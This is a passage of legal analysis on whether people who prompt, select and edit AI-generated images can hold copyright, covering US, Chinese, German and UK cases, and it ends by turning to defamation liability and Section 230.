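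Law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the Office that a user whose prompts are sufficiently detailed could be an author of the result. Allen's most radical academic supporter is probably Edward Lee, who filed a brief on his side. In *Prompting Progress*, Lee (2023) argues that many prompted works easily meet the "extremely low" standard of creativity in *Feist*, while works a system generates autonomously do not. He finds no basis in the Constitution, the statute or the Supreme Court's decisions for requiring authors to control their results, avoid randomness or predict the finished work.

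Lee is right that no statute says an author must predict the work. His use of *Feist* is less convincing, because the low bar in that decision applies to creativity, and the dispute here is about whether *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* came from Allen. Allen's lawyers protested that the picture "literally won a state art competition", as IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) reported, but the Office had never claimed that it was dull.

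Samuelson and her colleagues have a stronger argument, because the difference between an idea and its expression is a matter of degree. "An opera in space" is an idea, but three sopranos in helmets and green crinolines, seen from behind, before a round window with a city beyond it, is getting close to expression. A painter who copied all those details from someone else's canvas might be infringing copyright. The Office objects that no written description can be complete and that Midjourney will randomise whatever is missing. But completeness can't be the standard, since Sarony didn't choose the weave of Wilde's coat. It would be enough for Allen to show that some of the expression in the picture came from his words, though he has almost no way of showing this without the prompts.

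The two sides also disagree about a sentence written in 1965 by Abraham Kaminstein, who then ran the Office. He wrote that the crucial question about computer-made works was whether a machine had "conceived and executed" the "traditional elements of authorship". Allen says the Office has turned one official's musings into a legal requirement, and the Office says Kaminstein was only restating settled law in plain terms. Kaminstein listed "selection" among the traditional elements, but he meant selection as an element in the work, such as a choice of poems for an anthology. This doesn't help Allen, because the choice of one picture over others is not an element in the picture.

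### Rolling dice

Most of the Office's evidence about how much control prompts gave users in 2022 comes from Midjourney's instructions. Midjourney recommended short, simple sentences and warned that the system "does not understand grammar, sentence structure, or words like humans". A user who asked for a party with "no cake" would probably get an image with a cake in it.

In one example from the file, a user asked for a happy white bunny with low ears in front of a rainbow. Of the four bunnies generated, several had high ears, one was missing an ear and at least one looked unhappy. In another, the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve green ceramic owls, no two of which had the same shape or the same eyes.

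The Office's 2025 report compares revising a prompt to rolling the dice again. It concludes that however often a user rewords and resubmits a prompt, the final picture shows that the user accepted the system's interpretation. On this view, Allen's 624 prompts count against him, because someone who could control the result would not have needed so many attempts.

That inference is too quick, since painters also make hundreds of studies and novelists throw away drafts. The comparison with dice isn't quite right either. Successive rolls of a die are independent and have the same odds, whereas Allen changed the odds when he revised his prompts. Adding "space helmet", for example, makes helmets far more likely. How much that should count for him depends on whether his choices along the way steered the picture towards what he wanted or only gave him more pictures to pick from.

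### How much a choice can convey

Information theory measures choices in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. Picking one item out of N conveys at most log₂ N bits. This calculation is an illustration, and no court uses it as a test of authorship.

Suppose that Allen entered exactly 624 prompts. At four pictures each, that makes 2,496. If he only looked through them all at the end and picked one, his choice conveyed at most

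log₂(2,496) ≈ 11.3 bits

which is about as much as two or three letters typed at random. His second choice, among the four variations, adds 2 bits. For comparison, the random seed behind a single grid is one of about 4.3 billion numbers, or 32 bits.

Now suppose instead that he picked one of the four pictures in every round, and that each pick shaped the pictures in the next. His choices could then convey up to

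624 × log₂(4) = 1,248 bits

or about 110 times as much, from the same number of pictures. The party game Twenty Questions depends on the same effect. Twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one thing from about a million, because every answer narrows down what remains. If only the last answer counted, nobody would ever win.

A commentator at the Antonin Scalia Law School asks whether fifty binary choices, or 624 prompts, are enough to make someone an author. Fifty binary choices that all affect the result could select one picture from more than a quadrillion. A person can therefore have more influence through a short process in which every choice affects the result than through a long one in which only the final choice does, so a court can't learn much from the number of prompts alone.

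In a footnote, the U.S. Copyright Office argues that nothing in the record shows that Midjourney used Allen's earlier prompts when it processed his last one. It adds that each time he could only accept an image whole or reject it and try again.

The second statement doesn't fit the Office's own account of the variations feature, which let Allen choose a picture and get four more like it. That choice steered the output, although the record describes him doing it only once. The first statement may be true, but it leaves out Allen, who could remember earlier results and adjust, much as a gunner corrects his aim after seeing where the last shot landed, even though the cannon keeps no record of it.

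Correcting a prompt works only if the correction has a roughly predictable effect. Midjourney normally starts from fresh noise each time, so when Allen changed a word and got a different picture, he couldn't easily tell whether the word or the noise had made the difference. Over several hundred attempts, he might have found that certain phrases reliably gave him the arches or the gold light he wanted, or he might have drifted from picture to picture. The full list of prompts, in order, with the pictures they produced, would be strong evidence of which happened, and Allen's refusal to disclose it seems to weaken his case most on this point.

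Even if Allen steered the image, that may not be enough. If each round only made the picture grander or warmer, the Office can argue that he spent 624 rounds on an idea, and can quote his own motion's statement that he "refined this idea over 600 times". The calculation can't settle this, because it measures only how much a choice could determine, regardless of what the choice was about. Someone who picked from each grid by tossing two coins would score as well as Allen. The calculation also omits the wording of the prompts, which could easily convey more than the picks did.

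We may not learn much about newer tools from a ruling on these facts. The same footnote excludes models from early 2025 onwards that let a user edit a picture in plain English. A user of those models can ask for a red dress and, if the edit works, keep everything else as it was. Each accepted edit carries over to the next, so this process is much closer to the second calculation than to the first.

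### Ways to decide less

Judge Martinez might not have to decide how many prompts make someone an author. Allen sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside agency decisions that are arbitrary, capricious or contrary to law. The Office maintains that the judge must defer to its findings about how Midjourney works. He need not defer to its reading of the statute, because the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) that courts must interpret statutes for themselves. Whether Allen is an "author" is a question of both fact and law. Battat (2026) argues that courts should treat authorship as a mixed question in which the law predominates, so that the facts of a person's contribution matter but judges have the final say. That would give Allen a better chance than the Office's approach does.

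The judge could uphold the Office's refusal on a narrower ground, the missing disclaimer, without deciding whether a prompt can ever make its writer an author. Allen's motion claims only that "at least some" of the picture reflects his creative decisions. If more than a trivial part does not, the Office's rules required him to disclaim that part, and he wouldn't. If Allen wins, the judge would probably order the Office to reconsider his application rather than register the picture. The Office cites earlier cases in which courts declined to order it to register a work.

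A group of professors who supported Thaler at the Supreme Court cited Allen's 600 prompts as evidence that the Office's guidelines are unworkable. According to IPWatchdog's *Professors Press SCOTUS to Affirm Copyright Protection for AI-Created Works* (2025), their brief said that no American case had yet granted copyright in AI-generated work, even where the human contribution was substantial. The Office says it has registered thousands of works made using AI, but those registrations cover what the human added. In *Vibe Coding Authorship*, Lee extends the complaint to software, where people increasingly describe a program in ordinary language and let an AI system write the code. He argues that the Office's view has dramatically shrunk copyright in computer programs. The woman in *S.O.S.*, decided in 1989, had also described a program for others to write, but human programmers wrote it, so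 the code had authors.

### A sunset in the style of Van Gogh

On 8 May 2026 a second lawsuit, *Suryast U.S. Enterprises, LLC v. Perlmutter*, began in California. Ankit Sahni had photographed a sunset over a building and told AI image-editing software to render the photograph in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. The Office refused several times to register the result. Sahni argues that the Office applied a blanket rule against AI and ignored the facts of his case.

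IP & Media Law Updates suggests that Sahni's facts may be stronger than Allen's. Sahni started from a photograph he had taken himself, which is still visible in the finished picture. In its own report, the Copyright Office accepts that authors keep their rights in work of theirs that remains perceptible in an AI output. It is also unclear what Sahni would have to disclaim, since the software worked directly on his photograph.

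Sahni could presumably disclaim the brushwork. The law blog counts his choice of Van Gogh's style as a creative selection that is visible in the picture, but anyone may use a style, because it is an idea, and the software placed each swirl. Sahni's best argument is that he fixed the positions of the building and the sky when he pointed the camera. That argument would help people who give an AI system their own photographs or drawings, but it would do little for Allen, who gave Midjourney only words and settings.

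## Zarya of the Dawn and A Single Piece of American Cheese: credit for arrangement only

Jason Allen turned down a registration that would have covered only his own contributions to his picture. Many other AI users have accepted such limits. The two best-known registrations of this kind are for a comic book and a picture of a woman with spaghetti for hair.

### The comic book

Kris Kashtanova wrote the words of *Zarya of the Dawn*, an 18-page comic, and generated the pictures with Midjourney. The US Copyright Office registered the comic on 15 September 2022, according to Cooley's *US Copyright Office Grants Limited Registration for AI-Generated Graphic Novel* (2023). The application didn't mention AI, but after press reports did, the Office asked Kashtanova to explain how the pictures were made. On 21 February 2023, the Office wrote that it would cancel the certificate and issue a narrower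 one.

Robert Kasunic, a senior official at the Office, considered each part of the comic separately in that letter, which The Fashion Law describes. The words stayed registered because Kashtanova had written them without AI. The selection and arrangement also stayed registered, because Kashtanova had chosen which pictures to include, cropped and framed them, and placed them with the text on each page. Kasunic cited *Urantia*, where the humans had also gained copyright by arranging material they hadn't composed.

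The new certificate left out the pictures themselves. Kashtanova had described entering "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts" until the results came as close as possible to what they had in mind. Kasunic answered that effort doesn't make anyone an author and that users can't predict what Midjourney will generate. The point about prediction looks weaker now that the Office treats the issue as control rather than predictability. He also contrasted Midjourney with editing software, whose users choose what to change in an image and take specific steps to change it.

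Kashtanova had retouched two of the pictures. In one, the Office found the changes to Zarya's mouth too slight to count as human authorship. In the other, Kashtanova had used Midjourney and Photoshop together to age a face, and the Office couldn't tell which program had done what. Kasunic accepted that substantial edits could be human authorship, and said the new certificate would not exclude any that Kashtanova had made.

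A stranger may therefore print one of the unretouched pictures on a mug, but may not reprint the comic or copy its words. It is less clear whether a publisher could keep all the pictures in order and write a new story around them. The certificate covers the arrangement of pictures and text together, though Kashtanova could argue that the choice and order of the pictures are creative enough on their own.

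### The rule on modifying and arranging

The U.S. Copyright Office turned this approach into a general rule in its January 2025 report. Someone who creatively arranges or modifies AI material can have copyright in the arrangement as a whole or in the changes, but not in the AI material itself. A film with AI-generated backgrounds is still copyrightable, even if the backgrounds alone are not. Two or three elements are generally too few for an arrangement to qualify.

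Users can also contribute their own material. In March 2023 Kashtanova registered *Rose Enigma*, made by giving an AI system a hand-drawn portrait and a prompt. The outline of the mask, the position of the nose and the arrangement of the roses came from the drawing and remained visible, so the registration covers them. It excludes the realistic shading, which the system added. Kashtanova's claim there is to the drawing, whereas the claim to the visual side of *Zarya* is mostly to the arrangement of the images.

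The U.S. Copyright Office's report also applies the rule within a single picture. In an example it reproduces from Midjourney, a user generates a meadow with a trail, draws around part of the image, and has the system regenerate that part as a stream. The Office says that such tools, unlike prompts alone, can let a user control "the selection and placement of individual creative elements". Whether the result is original enough depends on the case. The report mentions a similar feature in ChatGPT that lets a writer highlight a passage and ask for changes to it, so the same reasoning could presumably apply to an essay.

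### Thirty-five changes in ten minutes

The report came out on 29 January 2025. The next day the Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, made by Kent Keirsey, the chief executive of the AI image software company Invoke. The image shows a woman's face in fragments like stained glass, with a third eye on her forehead and a slice of cheese melting over her spaghetti hair.

Keirsey's initial prompt, which the copyright scholar William Patry reprints in *Cheese and AI* on the Patry Copyright Blog, asked for fractured glass with faces in the facets, glazed brushstrokes and "spaghetti noodle hair". The software generated three pictures. Keirsey picked one, put it on a larger digital canvas and changed it by inpainting.

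Inpainting regenerates part of a picture and leaves the rest alone. The user marks an area, describes what should go there, and sets how far the system may depart from the original. The system adds noise to the marked area and then removes it step by step, as an image generator does with a whole picture, using the surroundings to make the new patch fit. Much of the old patch survives at a low setting, while at the highest the system more or less starts that area again. The user can keep the result or reject it and try again.

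Keirsey did this more than 35 times in about ten minutes. He added the third eye, the cheese, an upper body and some internal organs, and refined existing parts.

Invoke first applied in August 2024, but the Office refused registration because it found that the picture lacked the necessary human authorship. The company then sent a time-lapse video of Keirsey at work and an explanation of what he had done. Winshel, in *U.S. Copyright Office Grants Registration to AI-Generated Artwork*, quotes the Office's reply, in which it found enough human authorship in the "selection, arrangement, and coordination of the AI-generated material". The Office also referred to Invoke's argument that the picture was like a collage, in which an artist assembles pieces that other people made.

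Invoke (2025) overstated the decision by calling it a "landmark ruling". Nobody had opposed the application, and a registration certificate creates only a presumption that the copyright is valid, which an opponent can try to rebut in court. The decision seems more like an extension of *Zarya* than the significant departure described in DDG's *Artificial intelligence and copyright* (2025), a French law firm's note. The Office had already accepted in *Zarya* that a person can earn copyright by arranging AI pictures on a page, and in Keirsey's case it accepted the same for arranging AI patches within one picture.

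### What a rival may copy

Invoke claimed the selection, coordination and arrangement of the inpainted parts, and expressly excluded the parts themselves. If a T-shirt company printed only the slice of cheese or only the third eye, Invoke could not use the registration to stop it, because each is a single generated element. The company could also print the picture Keirsey started from, if it could get hold of it, because he had only prompted for that picture and picked it from three.

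If the company sells posters of the finished picture, it has copied the position of everything Keirsey put there, which the registration covers, so Invoke could sue. Painting out one of the organs first wouldn't help the company much, since even a thin copyright covers near-complete copying. But a poster with only the eye and the cheese in their original positions would probably be safe, because the Office regards two or three elements as too few for a copyrightable arrangement.

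The case is harder if a rival generates a new eye, new cheese and new organs and puts each in the same place. The rival has copied only the arrangement, which is all that Invoke claimed. A court might find infringement, or it might say that cheese on a woman's head is an idea that anyone can use. As Winshel points out, the strength of these registrations will become clear only when their owners sue for infringement.

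Invoke's copyright is nearly as useful as a painter's against somebody who copies the whole picture. But Invoke is worse off than a painter if it wants to license the parts, because other companies can use them without paying.

Compilers, like the collector of sea shanties, have always received credit for their arrangement but not for the material they arrange. A reader of Edward Lee's blog found it absurd that placing the cheese on the head counts as human artistry while the cheese does not, when almost any other way of depicting a slice of cheese would have qualified. The reader's real complaint is that nobody owns the cheese, which follows from the rule that authors must be human rather than from how copyright treats arrangement.

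### Prompting a picture and prompting a patch

In ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI-generated image received copyright registration based on "selection, coordination, and arrangement"*, Lee, whose academic work supports Allen, welcomed the registration. But he thinks the Office's line between inpainting and prompting is artificial, because inpainting is itself a way of prompting. The user asks for melting cheese and the system determines how the cheese looks, just as it does when the prompt describes a whole picture. Lee grants that inpainting gives more direct control over the elements, but he thinks the only legal test should be whether a person has made a minimally creative selection or arrangement, by whatever means. He had already objected, in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Office Report on Authorship & AI (PDF)* (2025), that selecting and editing can't be separated from the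 repeated prompting that accompanies them.

The Office can reply that someone who inpaints decides where each piece goes. If a user prompts for a whole picture with cheese on the woman's hair, the system may put the cheese beside her or leave it out, as it left out the wood in the Office's test with the cat. But if the user marks the top of her head, the new cheese can only appear there, and it stays there while the user works on her forehead. Choosing the spot this way is much more like Sarony moving a drapery than anything Allen is known to have done. It is also like using the editing software that Kasunic had contrasted with Midjourney.

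This is a good reply, but it doesn't fit the statute perfectly. The statute's definition of a compilation requires preexisting material. A collage artist has the scraps of paper before deciding where to glue them, whereas Keirsey chose a spot and the system then made the cheese there. The Office could answer that each patch exists by the time the user decides to keep it, and that the finished picture is an assembly of the patches the user kept. That is plausible, though it stretches the definition, and the Patry Copyright Blog describes the picture as a "sui generis" (one of a kind) type of compilation.

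Lee's objection gets stronger as image models get better at following written layouts. Suppose a user writes that the cheese should cover the left half of the woman's hair and stop just above her eyebrows, and the system reliably does exactly that. The user has controlled the position of the cheese about as well as someone who marked the area with a mouse. The Office's distinction made sense in 2022 because Midjourney often ignored such requests, so users couldn't reliably control placement with words. A user who can should get the same credit as one who uses a mouse.

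Lee also notes that the courts will make the final decision. Allen's case was still pending in July 2026, when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) discussed it.

### How little was enough

Patry thought Keirsey made only slight changes to the picture and spent little time on them. Winshel agreed that the final picture is not markedly different from the first, and inferred that the threshold for registration is low. Invoke said it had wanted to find that threshold, which it called the "floor", rather than make a masterpiece.

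The ten minutes Keirsey took shouldn't count against him if the labour of writing 624 prompts earns Allen no credit. The comparison will still annoy people who spent weeks prompting and got no credit for it.

A better criticism is that Keirsey changed little. Most of what a viewer notices first, such as the glassy face and the spaghetti hair, was in his original prompt. But Invoke can own only the arrangement he created, so fewer creative changes mean a narrower copyright. Still, a person who sees that the Office has registered the picture may well assume that the copyright covers the cheese too.

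### Why records matter

The Office later registered the same picture it had refused. It had finished its report in the meantime, but Patry thinks it changed its mind because it saw the choices Keirsey had made.

People looking at an oil painting can usually assume that the painter put everything where it is, but with an AI picture they can't tell whether the user chose to add a third eye or the system happened to generate one. The U.S. Copyright Office examines about half a million applications a year and relies on what applicants send it. A user who made many creative choices but can't show them may therefore do no better than a user who made none. Kashtanova had this problem with the aged face, because nothing showed which lines came from Photoshop.

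Invoke sells software with a Provenance Records feature, on by default, that saves the models and settings a user chose and stores every accepted patch as a separate layer. DDG advises companies to film the process or, more simply, to save their prompts and outputs with timestamps.

Copyright doesn't depend on keeping records, so a user without them may own a valid copyright but be unable to prove it. Records also help people write an accurate disclaimer, and errors in a disclaimer can have serious consequences. In *Oliver v. Meow Wolf* (2023), which wasn't about AI, a court invalidated a registration because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude something another person had created.

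A complete record can also hurt a claim if it shows someone accepting whatever the system offered. Patry doubts that many people will have the tools and legal advice that Invoke had from the start. Those who do may be tempted to regenerate parts of a picture they were already happy with, just to have more choices to show the examiner.

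## Li v. Liu: courts outside the United States that credit prompting and choosing

Nine months after the U.S. Copyright Office removed the pictures from Kris Kashtanova's registration, a Beijing court held that a person who had prompted an AI for a picture was the author of the whole picture. Chinese courts have since become harder to convince. Germany and the United Kingdom apply different tests, and the British one may give a user copyright even if the user made no creative choices.

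### How Li made the portrait

On 24 February 2023, Li used Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people can run on their own computers, to make a photograph-like close-up of a young woman at dusk. Li later repeated the process on video for the court. The Beijing Internet Court's judgment in *Li v. Liu* (2023) records each step.

Li first picked a model for realistic Asian faces from the thousands that people share online, and added a smaller one for hanfu, a traditional Chinese style of dress. The prompt listed the kind of picture, the subject, the setting and the style, with phrases such as "golden hour" and "film grain". Li also used a negative prompt, which listed what to leave out, writing a few of its terms, such as "cartoon", and copying the rest from an online forum. Li then set the number of noise-removing steps to 33, the height to 768 pixels, the strength of the prompt's influence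 to 9, and the seed to 2692150200.

After seeing the first picture, Li made three changes, one at a time: setting the weight of the hanfu model to 0.75, changing the last three digits of the seed from 200 to 199, and adding nine words and phrases to the prompt, including "cool pose". Li published the fourth picture.

Neighbouring seeds produce unrelated noise, so changing the seed was another random draw, even though it looks like a fine adjustment. Li kept the seed fixed for the other two changes and so, unlike Jason Allen, could easily see what each one did.

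### What counted as intellectual input

Chinese copyright covers original "intellectual achievements" in literature, art and science. The court counted selecting the picture that met expectations as one part of Li's intellectual input, along with designing the woman's appearance, choosing the prompts and their order, and setting the parameters.

The judges accepted that Li had drawn nothing and that the model had "drawn" essentially all the lines and colours. They still found the picture original because Li had designed the figure through prompts, laid out the composition through settings, and adjusted both after seeing a first result. In general, they wrote, the more a request differs from other people's and the more specifically it describes the picture's elements, the more personal expression it shows.

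The court was generous to credit the number of steps and the strength setting, since neither places anything in the picture. Li had found by trial and error that a picture's proportions affect how much of a person appears, so setting them was a choice about composition, though a coarse one. Elmahjub (2025), in *The algorithmic muse and the public domain*, credits Li with selecting from over 150 prompts, which would make the decision easier to defend. But the judgment describes only four pictures, and the larger number may be a count of the separate words and phrases in the prompts.

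At the hearing, Li changed individual prompts and settings and got different pictures. The court inferred that different people would get different results, so the portrait was not a "mechanical" product that comes out the same whoever makes it. The U.S. Copyright Office ran the same prompt twice in its own experiment and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Together, the experiments show that a user's words influence the picture but don't determine it. This is true of practically every image generator, so neither experiment can show whether a particular user did enough to count as the picture's author.

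### Why the model's maker was not the author

The model could not be an author, because Chinese law recognises only people, companies and other organisations as authors. The court regarded the model's designers as makers of a creative tool. They had put thought into the model, but they never intended to make this picture, didn't decide in advance what it would contain, and took no part in generating it. The court also noted that they claimed no rights in the output in their licence.

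The judges also considered the U.S. Copyright Office's comparison against Allen, to a client instructing a painter. They agreed that the painter would normally be the creator. But a painter has his own will and applies his own judgement, whereas a model, they wrote, has no free will and is not a legal person. Since only one person was involved, they treated the model as that person's tool, like a camera.

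This doesn't quite work, because the client has contributed the same thing whether a person or a machine then does the painting.

The court's better argument was that copyright exists to encourage creation and, as a matter of policy, should encourage people to create with the newest tools. Elmahjub replies that people already have reasons to polish AI pictures, such as professional standards and market demand, and that copyright in the whole output is too large a reward for a small contribution. He would protect only what the human added or arranged, much as the U.S. Copyright Office does.

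### An apology and 500 yuan

Liu had used the portrait to illustrate a poem on an account with 46,000 followers. The watermark with Li's user number was missing, and the court presumed that Liu had removed it. It therefore held that Liu had infringed Li's right to put the picture online and Li's right to be named as its author. Li had asked for 5,000 yuan. The court awarded the statutory minimum of 500 yuan (about $70) and ordered Liu to post a public apology for at least 24 hours. It added that Li had a duty to disclose the use of AI, and that the label "AI illustration" was enough.

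Liu argued that AI pictures are nearly worthless and submitted a listing offering more than 12,000 of them for 9.9 yuan, less than a thousandth of a yuan each. The court saw no proof that those pictures were comparable to Li's. The listing lends Elmahjub some support, since people hardly need encouragement to make AI pictures when so many are already for sale, but it is weak evidence about whether they would take the trouble to make good ones.

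### Half a heart and three chairs

*Li v. Liu* does not bind other Chinese courts, but it comes first in the Beijing Internet Court's *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), a list of model AI cases. The Changshu People's Court reached a similar result on 18 October 2024, in Lin Chen's case against the company Hangzhou Gaosi. Lin had used Midjourney and then Photoshop to make a picture of half a heart on a city waterfront, completed by its reflection in the water. China IP Law Update's *Chinese Court Again Rules AI-Generated Images Are Eligible for Copyright Protection* reports that a property company used the picture in a WeChat post and built a three-dimensional version at one of its developments. According to LexBlog, the court held that Lin had copyright in the picture, but that the three-dimensional object did not infringe it because only the concept was similar.

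Five months later, on 19 March 2025, the Zhangjiagang People's Court became the first Chinese court to refuse copyright in AI pictures, as China Law Insight notes. A designer named Feng had posted three Midjourney pictures of jelly-like butterfly chairs, together with her prompt, hoping to interest manufacturers. One approached her about a licence, but the talks failed. The defendants then used her prompt to generate similar designs, modified them over several rounds, and manufactured the chairs. Feng sought 200,000 yuan but was awarded nothing, and the Suzhou Intermediate People's Court rejected her appeal, according to *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

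The judge had asked Feng to recreate the pictures. Asia Business Daily's *AI Prompt-Generated Images Not Protected by Copyright* reports that the same words produced something completely different, and the court took this as a sign that Midjourney had made the design decisions. Li had done better on this point partly because Li knew the seed. That helped to prove that Li had generated the picture, but not that Li had decided what it would look like.

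Elmahjub adds that the Zhangjiagang court wanted proof of individual choices about things like layout, perspective, colour and lines. Li would have had trouble meeting that standard because the model drew the lines and colours.

### Proof of the process

The Beijing Internet Court has also become stricter about evidence. In September 2025 it announced a decision against Zhou, who claimed to have made a picture called "Cat Crystal Diamond Pendant" and had shared it in a group chat during a business partnership. The partner company used the picture in its promotions and argued that both sides had worked on the prompts. Zhou had kept no records of the process and tried to recreate it during the lawsuit. According to China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection*, the court found that the reconstruction only described the finished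 picture, using a software function that turns images into words. Zhou also lost on appeal. Li had relied on a reconstruction too, but it contained the actual prompts and settings.

Judge Wang Yanjie commented that generating a picture takes much less intellectual effort than painting one, so courts need to look closely at what each user did. The judge would accept evidence such as prompts, sketches, successive versions, and records of what the user selected and modified. Keeping the rejected pictures would therefore help somebody who wants credit for selecting. Allen might well lose in a Beijing court just because he withheld his prompts.

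Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners, describes a liberal period in 2023 and 2024 followed by gradual tightening. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the principle stayed the same and the facts differed, because Li and Lin had refined their pictures over several rounds while Feng claimed copyright in the output of a single pass. The facts did differ, but three adjustments aren't many, and it is hard to read the Zhangjiagang court's requirements as the standard that Li met.

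A Shanghai ruling also makes *Li v. Liu* harder to defend. The plaintiff had written six sets of prompts for fantasy jellyfish, butterflies and other subjects in the style of Alphonse Mucha. According to China IP Law Update's *Shanghai Huangpu District People's Court* (2026), someone using another Midjourney account had entered identical prompts and got similar images. The plaintiff claimed copyright in the prompts as literary works and lost on 6 November 2025. The Korean lawyer 정 (2026), in *공들인 프롬프트, 회사 권리가 될 수 있는가*, explains that the court considered the prompts abstract instructions rather than expression because they only listed conventional elements, with no logical structure. A prompt with a narrative or an unusual use of language might have qualified for copyright protection.

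Li's prompt was also a list of conventional elements. If such a list is only an idea, it is hard to see how the picture's expression could have come from it. The Beijing court could answer that Li's expression lay in the whole process, including the three adjustments, but then most of that expression would have to come from the adjustments.

Chinese courts still protect some AI-assisted work. A Guangzhou court gave two people suspended prison sentences for illegally recording and reselling more than 1,700 works in a case about AI-made short dramas. The defendants argued that the dramas were unprotected automated output, but the court disagreed because people had supplied original scripts, plot outlines and detailed prompts, according to Mondaq's *China court decision on AI copyright creation and copying*.

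On 7 September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of national guidance on AI disputes. But Zhao writes in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the guidance leaves questions about copyright unsettled.

### Free and creative choices

In the European Union, a work is original if it reflects its author's personality by expressing free and creative choices. The EU's Court of Justice applied this test to a portrait photograph in *Painer* (2011), and found that a photographer can make such choices when selecting the background, pose, lighting, framing and angle, and when developing the picture. In *Mio and konektra*, a December 2025 judgment about furniture, the court confirmed that the same test applies to useful objects and told national courts to look for creative choices in the object's form.

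The Munich Local Court applied the test to AI output on 13 February 2026, in a dispute over three logos. The court accepted that a person who uses AI can still be an author, but only if their prompts shape the output in an objective and clearly identifiable way, as Potter Clarkson's *A German court rules that AI-generated designs do not benefit from copyright* explains. General instructions that leave the design to the system are not enough, however many the person gives.

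The man who claimed copyright in the logos had documented his prompts. TCI Law's *Requirements for Copyright Protection for AI-generated Content* reports that the court examined the prompts in detail and still found none of the logos original. He compared himself to a sculptor who chisels a statue step by step, and pointed out that he had paid for a premium version of the software. The court answered that copyright does not reward "investment, time spent or diligence", which is close to what O'Connor wrote in *Feist*. The Decoder's *German court denies copyright protection for AI-generated logos* reports that the court also held that picking one of several AI proposals is not enough for copyright.

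This decision came from a low-level court, so other German judges may rule differently. It also leaves more room for users than the result suggests. CMS, a law firm, reads it as allowing copyright where carefully designed prompts, individual settings or selective revision give the output a human imprint. Li did some of each. A Munich judge would ask whether those choices were recognizable in the portrait, and might well credit the golden light to Li and almost everything else to the model.

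### The person who made the arrangements

Under section 9(3) of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a "computer-generated" literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work is the person who undertook "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". "Arrangements" here means the steps that bring the work about, not the ordering of its parts. The rule applies only if the work has no human author, so a user who contributes enough creativity is an ordinary author.

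RPC's *UK Government's report on copyright and AI* says that the person who made the arrangements will usually be whoever entered the prompts. That is likely but not certain, because the provider also made many of the arrangements. In *Nova Productions v. Mazooma Games* (2006), the judge decided that the author of the images shown on screen during a video game was the person who had designed the game, and said that the player had only played it. A user who describes a picture does more to determine it than that player did, but a provider could still cite the case.

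The rule also fits badly with the rest of copyright law. An artistic work must be original, and courts now look for originality in an author's own creative choices, but a work without a human author involves no such choices.

Mondaq's *UK Government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed* says that no other country has such a provision, but India's Copyright Act similarly names "the person who causes the work to be created".

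The British government would prefer to repeal section 9(3) but has not done so. In its consultation, 78% of online respondents opposed keeping the protection, often arguing that computer-generated works compete with human ones. In its March 2026 report, the government put off the decision until it has monitored developments further, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright and AI* (2026). The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) notes that AI-assisted works would still have copyright after repeal if a person had contributed creatively.

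### One prompt, ten pictures

Suppose a café owner types "a lighthouse in a storm, woodcut style", gets ten pictures, and puts the best one on the menu. A rival café copies it.

The café owner would now probably lose in China. The Beijing court counted selecting as intellectual input, but Li had also chosen models and settings and revised the result. The owner's case looks much more like Feng's. A few rounds of changes, with evidence to prove them, would improve the owner's chances considerably.

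Better records wouldn't help in Munich, because they would show only a short prompt that left the tower, the waves and the viewpoint to the system. Choosing one picture over nine others wouldn't help either, probably because the European test requires creative choices that appear in the form of the work, and this choice isn't visible there. The U.S. Copyright Office would also refuse to register the picture.

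According to Elmahjub, Japan's guidelines of May 2024 list selection from multiple outputs as a factor, along with the amount and content of the prompts, the number of attempts, and anything the person adds afterwards. The café owner did little that would count under the other three.

The owner's best chance is in the United Kingdom, where the quality of their choice wouldn't matter. If typing the prompt counts as making the necessary arrangements, and the originality problem doesn't defeat the claim, the owner has copyright in all ten pictures, including the nine left off the menu. If Parliament repeals section 9(3), the owner would have to show a creative contribution to the lighthouse picture, and a seven-word prompt may not be enough.

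## Jones v. Dirty World: liability for choosing what to publish

Copyright gives people little credit for choosing a finished work and publishing it, but defamation law has long treated that choice as serious. Under the common law, the rules judges have built up case by case, a person who repeats a libel is liable much as its first author is. When a newspaper prints a reader's letter accusing a grocer of fraud, the editor's decision to print it causes nearly all the harm, and the newspaper can't avoid liability by pointing out that the reader wrote it.

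The law is more lenient with people who merely pass material along. A bookshop or library that distributes an author's words is liable only if it knew or had reason to know that they were defamatory. Judge Paul Matey, in a separate opinion in the Third Circuit's *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), finds much the same rule in the old law on telegraph companies. An operator who transmits the words "John is a crook" usually doesn't know whether they are true.

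Publishers were once liable for a defamatory statement even if they had no reason to doubt it. The Supreme Court has since required proof of fault. Public figures must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, and private people must usually show at least negligence.

### From bulletin boards to Section 230

Two early internet cases showed that when liability depends on editing, a company that removes the worst posts can be worse off than one that reviews nothing. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court compared CompuServe's forum to "an electronic, for-profit library" because the company did not review what subscribers posted. It held that CompuServe was not liable for a libel it didn't know about. Four years later, in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, a New York judge held that Prodigy could be liable as a publisher because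 it screened its bulletin boards to keep them suitable for families.

Congress reversed that result in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating a provider or user of an online service as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. That could be a website, an AI company or an individual.

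In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an appeals court held that the shield covers a publisher's ordinary decisions about whether to run, withdraw or change other people's material, even after somebody has complained. Most courts have followed *Zeran*. Matey thinks they are wrong about complaints, because Congress knew the difference between publishers and distributors and mentioned only publishers.

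### An email about stolen paintings

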